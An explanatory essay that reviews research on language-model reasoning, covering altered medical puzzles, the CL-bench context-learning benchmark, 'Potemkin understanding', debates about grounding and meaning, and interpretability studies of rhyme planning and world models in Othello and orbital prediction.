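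In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and at the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people fail to think of. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) changed the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where several of the researchers work.

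The researchers also altered a standard ethics case in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. In the altered version the parents have agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. This error is more worrying than the one about the surgeon because the advice would put a hospital in conflict with parents who had already agreed.

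In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2025), Soffer and colleagues report that they ran each question ten times on seven models. They present the puzzles as illustrations of a pattern they had already noticed, so the study shows that such errors occur but not how common they are.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the answer options but not the cases. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice medical test, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 18 and 25 answers each, but the article's text and table are inconsistent about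 which model lost how many.

The article's confidence intervals also seem to be based on 74 questions instead of 68, since their limits are all whole multiples of 1/74. The large drops would remain after a correction, but DeepSeek-R1's loss of six answers is too small to support a strong conclusion.

The altered questions require a judgment that the originals don't, so Bedi and colleagues aren't quite right to argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same. On an ordinary exam question, a student can pick the option that seems best without being sure that the others are wrong. With the best option gone, the student has to decide whether the next best is good enough. In the published example, the right answer was "Reassurance", so choosing "none" means being confident that the patient needs none of the other options. Doctors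 would probably lose some marks as well, but the study didn't test any.

The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* raises a different question: whether the models lack the skill or apply it unreliably. This can't be determined from the scores. But the two reasoning models' scores fell the least, which would make sense if many of the other models' errors came from choosing a familiar option without working through the rest.

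A third group wrote new cases in which the usual clinical response is wrong. Their test, mARC-QA, presented in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025), is based on the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a practiced solution even where it no longer fits. In one question, a woman comes to the emergency room with a numb, bluish arm and no pulse at the wrist. A baby snake about two feet long is wrapped tightly around the arm, and she says it isn't venomous. The options include amputating the arm, taking an X-ray, injecting the snake with a sedative and removing the snake. A lost pulse after an injury normally calls for urgent tests or surgery, but the obvious first step here is to remove the snake.

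Models of the time, including o1, did poorly on these questions compared with physicians. In January 2026, researchers repeated the test with newer reasoning models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and found that the strong ones avoided the traps. The other medical results above have no retest, but this one suggests that they are probably out of date too.

However, a clinical reflex exists because it is usually right. As with the impossible requests, a test containing only exceptions can't detect a model that always rejects the reflexive answer, and such a model could be dangerous with ordinary patients. Bedi and colleagues at least scored both the original and altered versions of each question, although a bias toward "none" could still have raised a model's score on the altered ones.

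### CL-bench: when the answer is in the document

An altered riddle changes only one fact, but at work people often give a model a whole manual, contract or rulebook that contains nearly everything that matters. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether models can learn from such material. It has 500 contexts (the documents or data supplied in the prompt) and 1,899 tasks based on them.

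To make sure the models couldn't already know the material, experts invented some of it, such as the laws and court cases of a fictional country. They altered real material, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. As a check, they gave a model the tasks without the contexts, and it solved fewer than 1% of them.

Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, about 17 on average and 31,607 across all tasks. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. GPT-5.1 marked the answers, and people who checked 100 of its judgments agreed with more than 90% of them.

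In one task, the model is given the software documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wants drone D-998 to take hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and asks the model to skip the safety checks with a function called *force_launch_override()*. The documentation contains no such function, but it has one for requesting airspace, which the law requires. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the nonexistent function, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria, so it failed the task.

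The table shows results for five of the ten models at launch, all with reasoning switched on. The last three columns give the percentage of failed answers with each kind of error, and one answer can have more than one kind.

| Model | Tasks solved | Ignored the context | Misapplied the context | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
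| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. A task counted as solved only if every criterion was met, so small error rates add up and the score understates how much the models got right. GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% would correspond to meeting about 92% of the criteria if its errors were independent. The true share is probably lower, because misunderstanding a document affects several criteria at once, but it could still be well above half. The 23.7% matters to a lawyer who needs every clause to be right, but may not matter to someone who wants a first draft to correct.

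Better models ignored the context somewhat less often than weaker ones, but misapplied it about as often. They had apparently improved more at finding the relevant passage than at working out what follows from it. Results also varied by type of task, and models solved an average of only 11.8% of tasks that required them to discover a pattern in data or work out how a simulated system behaves. More reasoning helped a little. GPT-5.1 scored 21.2% at low effort and 23.7% at high effort. Longer inputs lowered every model's score.

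Progress since then is hard to judge. In June 2026, Wizwand's *CL-Bench*, a page that collects published results, listed a best solve rate of 26%, hardly more than at launch. But those results cover only the models that researchers chose to test, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better.

*CL-bench Life* (2026) moved the test from professional documents to everyday material, such as group conversations, scattered notes with later corrections and records of someone's activities. It has 405 tasks and 5,348 criteria, and was still very difficult for ten leading models in April 2026. Everyday material poses an additional problem because later information can replace earlier information. If someone writes that dinner is at seven and later moves it to eight, both times are in the supplied text but only the second still holds.

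### When should a model distrust the text?

Some CL-bench contexts contradict what models learned in training, and the marking scheme rewards following the context. But the main results don't separate these contexts from those that are just new to the model. A model that failed to apply an invented law may have fallen back on real law or overlooked the paragraph stating the invented one. Telling these apart would take two versions of the same document, differing only in whether a rule agrees with common knowledge or contradicts it.

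Whether a model should follow a supplied text depends on what the text does, and some texts set rules. In most of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City they generally may not. If a driver supplies the city's traffic rules and asks about such a turn in Manhattan, the answer is no, no matter how often the training data describes such turns as legal. A lease, a club's bylaws and the house rules of a card game also set rules, which can be unusual without being wrong.

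The invented legal systems in CL-bench come closest to testing this. Every model solved at least 29% of the tasks on applying regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%, well above its overall score. Models did much worse at giving legal advice, which also requires weighing evidence and working out whose interests are at stake. For Qwen 3 Max, the gap was more than 25 points. Finding and applying a stated rule is evidently one of the easier ways to use a document, even when the law is new to the model.

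Other documents report facts, which can be wrong. Suppose a leaflet gives the single adult dose of paracetamol as 5,000 mg, when the usual maximum is 1,000 mg. A model has good reason to distrust this figure, because the claim is about the world, the model's own knowledge of the subject is well established, and repeating the figure as advice could get someone killed. If the user had only asked what the leaflet says, 5,000 mg would be the right answer, preferably with a warning. One CL-bench criterion makes this distinction properly by requiring a film's production budget "as stated in Source 1".

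A model that distrusts a prompt's wording still shouldn't silently replace it. The models that advised overriding the parents' refusal did this, replacing the consent described in the prompt with the usual refusal. A doctor would know the family had agreed, but a reader who knew less about the case might not notice the change. It is safer to state the conflict and answer both readings. For the two cars, a model could reply that they never meet as the question is written, but would meet after about 2 hours and 18 minutes if the user meant that they drive toward each other.

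## Explaining a concept and using it

A model that misapplies a rule from a document can often still explain the rule correctly. A good explanation is usually enough to show that a person understands. Whether it shows anything similar in a model depends partly on what understanding is, which philosophers and linguists dispute. But researchers can test part of the question by having models use a concept they have just explained.

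### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language, namely what the speaker wants to get across.
2. A model trained to predict text receives only form.
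3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn how it relates to anything outside language.
4. Therefore such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it sees.

They illustrate the third premise with a story. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and an octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict one person's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. Small talk goes well. When the other castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still give a plausible reply, "Cool idea, great job!", because that usually followed similar messages. Then a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

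A second example is a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen what any program outputs. Bender and Koller say it could not run a program, because the code doesn't include that information. They concede that real code often comes with tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, but they count these as information beyond form.

### Which premises an experiment can test

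The first premise is a definition, so no experiment can refute it. The second is a claim about training, and it no longer holds for the leading models, which also learn from images, human ratings and programs that check their answers.

The third premise predicts that a system trained only on form will eventually fail a sensitive enough test. In 2019, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice on such questions, but they were trained on more than form, so their success doesn't refute the premise.

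It's also unclear what result would count against Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. Bender and Koller write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might only show that translation doesn't require understanding. If someone can give that reply to every success, no success will require them to give up the argument.

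A fairer test is to ask a model trained only on text about something outside text, such as color or direction. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few color names with their numerical color codes, and it gave good codes for other colors. Such codes may have appeared in its training data, but it also learned direction words such as "left" and "north" from examples in small grid worlds drawn with text characters, even when the researchers rotated the worlds. Text evidently contains much information about how colors relate to other colors and directions to other directions, although the model needed examples to connect those relations to the codes and grids.

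### Two replies

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the first premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, arguing that a word's meaning comes mostly from how the concept relates to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online, and it would still be a stamp if, roughly, someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. People also understand "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists. If this view is right, a model that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery already has part of the meaning. Researchers can then study the model's internal states to find out whether it has learned those relations.

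Relations alone leave a gap, however. A map and its mirror image show the same distances between all the towns, so the distances can't settle which one fits the country. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make this objection in general terms: many networks of concepts are equally coherent, and something has to tie one of them to the actual world. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

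- **Referential:** a connection to the thing itself.
- **Sensorimotor:** a connection to perception and movement.
- **Relational:** connections to other words or concepts.
- **Communicative:** agreement between speakers about what they mean.
- **Epistemic:** a connection to a store of knowledge, such as a database.

They consider referential grounding fundamental because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations to each other but don't explain how any representation came to be about the world.

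On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long causal chain, and if evolution or training preserved it because it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it, because smoke doesn't meet that condition.

Text meets the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because others have told them about it, and a model likewise relies on what others have written. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to fine-tuning that rewards true answers, since whether an answer is true depends on the world. This is plausible, although human raters can only reward what they believe to be true. In a blog post about the final version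 of the paper, they add that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, for example when a model that predicts board-game moves comes to track the board. They also stress that having states about the world doesn't amount to having a mind or understanding language.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the opposite view, arguing that an expression can have many interpretations, that the speaker's intentions determine which is correct, and that models lack the necessary intentions. Scores alone can't settle this question either. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense.

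### Why a few questions can test a person

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when a correct answer is good evidence of understanding. People tend to misunderstand a concept in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. Asking for the definition is therefore enough to reveal the mistake.

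To put this formally, let an interpretation *f* assign 1 to every example or definition it accepts as valid and 0 to every other, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone set if, for every interpretation *f* that a person might hold,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

Exams rely on this condition, but it covers only the interpretations people hold, and a model might have others. It could then answer everything in *S* correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

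Their main example is the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Here is a verse with a gap:

> The gulls came in across the bay,
> The nets hung out to dry,
> We watched the ferry slip ____
> Beneath a paling sky.

The missing word has to rhyme with "bay", so "away" works. "Past" makes sense but breaks the scheme. GPT-4o explained the ABAB scheme correctly but wrote words that didn't rhyme when it had to use it, then recognized that they didn't rhyme. In the verse above, that would be like filling in "past" and then agreeing that it doesn't rhyme with "bay".

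Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person would give this combination of answers. That seems too strong, since a person in a hurry might. GPT-4o also wasn't trained to produce a chain of thought before answering, so it may have committed to a word before checking how it sounds.

### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

To find out how common such failures are, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. There were four tasks:

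- **Defining:** explain the concept. This served as the keystone.
- **Classifying:** decide whether an example fits the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
- **Generating:** write an example under extra conditions, such as one about friendship that contains dialogue and the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

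The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then failed at using a concept they had defined correctly. A random guess is right half the time in classification, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make guessing score 1. The table gives both the original and doubled rates.

| Model | Classifying, published rate | Classifying, wrong | Generating, wrong | Editing, wrong |
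|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The doubling has led readers both to overestimate and to underestimate the models' failure rates. Someone who sees 0.55 may think the models misclassified more than half the examples, when they misclassified about 28%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, corrects this but also halves the rates for generating and editing, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled. For example, GPT-4o's published rate for generating game-theory examples is 0.78, the undoubled result of seven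 failures on nine concepts.

The post's other objections are better. Students often memorize a definition without being able to apply it, so a definition is a weaker keystone than Mancoridis and colleagues assume. They also didn't ask people the same questions, so nobody knows how large the gap between defining and applying a concept is in humans. They tried adding correct classifications to the keystone, which helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions all correctly, and a model with 90% accuracy on independent questions would do that only 35% of the time.

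Some of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. One generating task asked for a table of nine outcomes with an exact number of Pareto-optimal ones and no repeated payoffs. Someone who understands the idea could still make a mistake comparing the outcomes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generating task, but no model failed more than 27% of the generating tasks on psychological biases. The models did worse at classifying biases, with error rates of 31 to 41%. They had to judge posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I Overreacting", and the answer key was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements.

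### Does the model agree with itself?

A model might have a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, or no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate request whether each of its own items fit the concept. They doubled these error rates too. Before doubling, GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini. The reasoning models of early 2025 were already fairly consistent on this test. But DeepSeek-R1 also failed about half of the editing tasks, so a consistent model can still apply a concept incorrectly.

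The researchers then tried a broader test based on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. It also graded versions of the answers after inserting an error into them. The grades were wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on Potemkin understanding, because a grader can also miss errors. It is more safely a lower bound on mistakes, since the test can't distinguish a slip in counting generations from a misunderstanding of cousins.

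### Later models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 32-concept test on the models of late 2026, but related tests suggest that the gap between explaining a concept and using it has not closed completely. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent models sometimes stated a grid-puzzle rule correctly as a program and then contradicted it in another task.

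*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice when someone has tampered with a definition. For 69 definitions, every model missed the problem. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One of these definitions described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but didn't say that the failure must be in the primary component. The reasoning models may have filled in the missing words, as many engineers would. In some other cases, however, a model noted the problem in its chain of thought but still accepted the definition, apparently because its confidence in a well-known definition outweighed its analysis.

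### Comparing concepts with people's

Researchers can also compare models' concepts with people's without marking any answer right or wrong. For *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. Some questions were about things such as emotion, for example how exciting or calming a "flower" is. Others were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or about movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

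The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings were less similar to a person's than two people's ratings were to each other. The table shows how many comparisons gave no evidence of such a gap, so a higher number means the models were closer to people.

| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, imagery and other non-sensorimotor features | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
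| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Every such result in the last two rows comes from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues compared how the ratings arranged words relative to one another, such as "pasta" close to "noodles" and far from "roses". In this comparison, the OpenAI models did nearly as well on sensory features as on non-sensorimotor ones, but clearly worse on movement. The Google models did clearly worse on both sensory and movement features.

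GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. The models trained on images agreed better with people on features related to vision and on some related features, such as touch. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But a general improvement would not obviously be larger for visual features, so the images probably helped.

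Ratings of this kind measure what a model knows about human experience, not whether it has that experience. But the experience isn't always necessary for understanding the concept. People born blind, for example, learn about colors largely through language and can organize them much as sighted people do.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a large difference between what models know and what they mention. They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", then compared how often each category of response came up for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. The models listed more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states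 than people did, and larger models did not reliably do better.

When the models instead rated words directly on features such as emotion, the best came within about 0.1 of human agreement. They could evidently reproduce much of what people associate with the words, but left it out when not prompted for it. This omission is weak evidence of a missing concept, because a chatbot may have learned to give dictionary-style answers.

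### Seeing the picture and believing it

Training on images doesn't ensure that a model's reasoning follows what an image shows. *TuringSpace* (November 2026) tested spatial understanding with interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The researchers read the full reasoning of open-weight models that worked from screenshots. More than four fifths of this reasoning relied on a wrong belief about the puzzle. The models switched to the right belief in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that they could no longer solve the puzzle.

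In 36 attempts, a model worked out all or most of the correct solution and then rejected it. In 86% of these attempts it made up an observation, and in 89% it relied on past experience it had never had. Being unable to read a picture can't fully explain these rejections, since the model had already found support for the right answer. The strongest closed models may recover from such mistakes more often. GPT-6 Astra revised its conclusions often enough to finish unfamiliar games, although their frames were grids of cells rather than ordinary pictures.

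Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model that receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels, depending on what its training rewarded. They find robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics more interesting, because training connects the models' visual input to their actions and to whether those actions succeed. The CAPTCHA errors show that a model can refer to something and still be unreliable about it. They don't count against grounding in this sense, since a false belief about a puzzle piece is still a belief about the piece.

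### Partial understanding or none

The Potemkin results count against the claim that language models have no understanding, if that means they can only recite definitions. A model that could only recite would classify examples at chance, but even the weakest of the seven models got two thirds right. Most of the models also wrote valid new examples more than half the time.

Partial understanding is harder to distinguish from a collection of shortcuts that each work for some examples. The two should lead to different patterns of error. Someone who believes that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables makes the same mistake every time, and a single correction fixes all of their later haikus. With a collection of shortcuts, a correction would fix some cases and leave others wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't correct the models and test them again, so the failure rates they measured fit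 either explanation.

If understanding instead requires the relation to the world that Bender and Koller describe, the disagreement is largely about how much of meaning a model must capture to count as understanding. Bender and Koller accept that text-trained models learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning, and Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models capture some aspects of it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew its chemical composition, when the word already meant something to them even though their concept was incomplete.

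## Inside the model: planning ahead, models of the world and written reasoning

A model that has grasped a concept and one that relies on a few shortcuts can give the same answers to many questions, so some researchers also study the computation behind the answers. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers for it, called activations. Anyone can record these numbers for an open-weight model, but finding out what they represent takes further experiments.

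### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as the word that will end the next line of a poem. If the probe predicts well, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Similarly, an order slip in a restaurant kitchen shows the table number, but the cook makes the same omelette whatever the number is.

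Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its activations by altering them while it runs and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. They can set some of the activations to zero (ablation), add a pattern to them (steering) or copy them from a run on another prompt (patching). In the car wash studies, GPT-OSS-20B's activations contained the hidden constraint but patching them didn't change its answers, so finding information in a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model uses it.

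Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe can predict a model's future words even when there is nothing to plan. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its next ten tokens are easy to predict, but the model only has to add two each time.

### Anthropic's rhyme experiment

The best-known evidence that a model plans ahead comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that the model wrote the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end. They tested this in four steps:

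1. They trained a second network to break the model's activations down into features, each of which stands for a recognizable concept, such as "rabbit".
2. They checked which features were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. These included features for words that rhymed with "grab it" and suited the subject.
3. They suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point. The model wrote a new line ending in "habit".
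4. They added a feature for "green" instead. The model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although it didn't rhyme.

When "rabbit" was suppressed, the rest of the line changed along with its last word. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the Plan?* that the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison to a starving animal. The model evidently chose an ending in advance and wrote toward it.

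The evidence is direct, but it comes from a few examples in one model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Claude's parameters aren't public. Anthropic also warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that interpreting the result for a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours.

### Planning in open-weight models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They call something planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write words that lead up to it (backward planning).

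Their simplest tasks look only a word or two ahead:

- *Someone who handles financial records is …* The model should continue with "an", because the next word is "accountant".
- *There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there …* The model should continue with "is", because the answer is 1.

All the models were good at writing "a" when it was correct, but only the 14-billion-parameter model also wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always wrote "a". On the dog questions, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

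The researchers found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the model wrote the preceding "a" or "an". Ablating these features made "an" less likely, and boosting them to five times their usual strength made it much more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Boosting random features didn't help. Ablating or boosting the planned-word features had little effect when the right article was "a", which a model can get right by default.

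The "accountant" feature evidently works through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an", and doesn't just raise the probability of "an" directly as half of a fixed phrase. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the feature while holding all the others constant, the effect became much weaker. The dog task also makes the fixed-phrase explanation less plausible, because "is 1 dog" is hardly a stock phrase.

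Couplets gave a weaker result. The larger models showed forward planning about 40% of the time, switching to a new rhyme when the researchers turned down the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and turned up those for another. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered second lines and had the model complete both while steering it toward the new rhyme. The altered line made the new rhyme almost no easier to reach, although it should have helped if the model had planned backward. The models mostly began the second line without preparing for its ending, and retrieved the rhyme from the first line only near the end.

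Maar and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and came to a more generous conclusion. Their steering vector is simple to calculate. To move a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they add

1.5 × (average activations for lines ending in -ain − average activations for lines ending in -ick)

at the end of the first line. This changed the rhymes in all the models. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had ended a line about a bird with "where true joy will sing", and after steering toward *-ight* it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

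They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. The words leading up to the rhyme must therefore have favored it. Planning could explain this, but a first line about pain also tends to produce a second line about pain, and this alone might favor some rhymes over others.

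Steering toward a different answer to a question also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and starts at one billion parameters, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found that only their largest model planned reliably. They disagree partly because they use different standards. Maar and colleagues accept a shift in the right direction, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether the model gets the article right without help.

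### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probing with patching in three model families. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break before the second line. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table shows the results for the largest model in each family.

| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
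|---|---|---|---|
| Probe can read the rhyme at the line break | yes | yes | yes |
| Patching the line break changes the rhyme | up to 63% of the time | almost never | almost never |
| Patching the last word of the first line changes the rhyme | only in layers before about 30 | in every layer | in every layer |

Using only probes, a researcher would have concluded that all three models plan at the line break, but only Gemma relies on the information there. In Gemma, most of the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break through five attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78%, but Maar and colleagues could also steer this model at the line break.

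The models that keep using the last word are harder to interpret. The activations at "sick" record the word the model has just read as well as any plan based on it, so replacing them with those for "pain" may be closer to editing the prompt than to changing a plan. Most of the models in Maar and colleagues' study could be steered well only at that word. It's fairly certain that Claude 3.5 Haiku and some Gemma models choose a rhyme in advance, but other models may use the first line to find a rhyme only when they reach the end of the second.

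### Choosing a word is easier than planning actions

Even the clearest of these results concerns a much easier kind of planning than stacking blocks or preparing a meal. A poet can write a line ending in "rabbit" in many ways, and no word in the line makes another impossible. In the three-block task, the goal is given, but the order of the steps is difficult because each action changes which actions are possible next. A model could therefore choose every rhyme in advance and still try to pick up a block with another one on top of it.

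There is also little sign of a general planning mechanism used for both rhyming and answering questions. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen think models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, starting with those that most reduce their errors in training.

The rhyme experiments show that a model trained to predict one token at a time can prepare for a later token. But they don't explain how reasoning models write valid formal plans of several hundred steps, because those models can work out the plan in their chain of thought instead of holding it in their activations.

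### A model that tracks an Othello board

Planning actions also requires keeping track of the situation they change. Researchers call an internal representation of a situation and the rules by which it changes a world model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for one in a small language model they had trained on 20 million random games of Othello. Othello players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3", without the board or the rules.

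The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because when one of the four possible opening moves was chosen and every game starting with it was left out of training, the resulting model's error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

A probe could classify each square as empty, black or white from the activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, so the model was using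 its internal representation of the board and not just recalling similar games.

These first probes had to be fairly complex. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), showed that a simpler, linear probe can also recover the board state if it is trained to predict whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than its color.

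### Good orbits and bad forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would apply its world model to a new task. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance *r* between them. To find out whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the force and had it predict the force elsewhere. A program then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. These are the correct law and the results for two samples of solar systems:

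- Newton: F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²
- Sample 1: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
- Sample 2: F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

When the researchers gave a simple method the true positions, velocities and masses, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time. The model's internal representation of orbits therefore did not make forces easy to learn.

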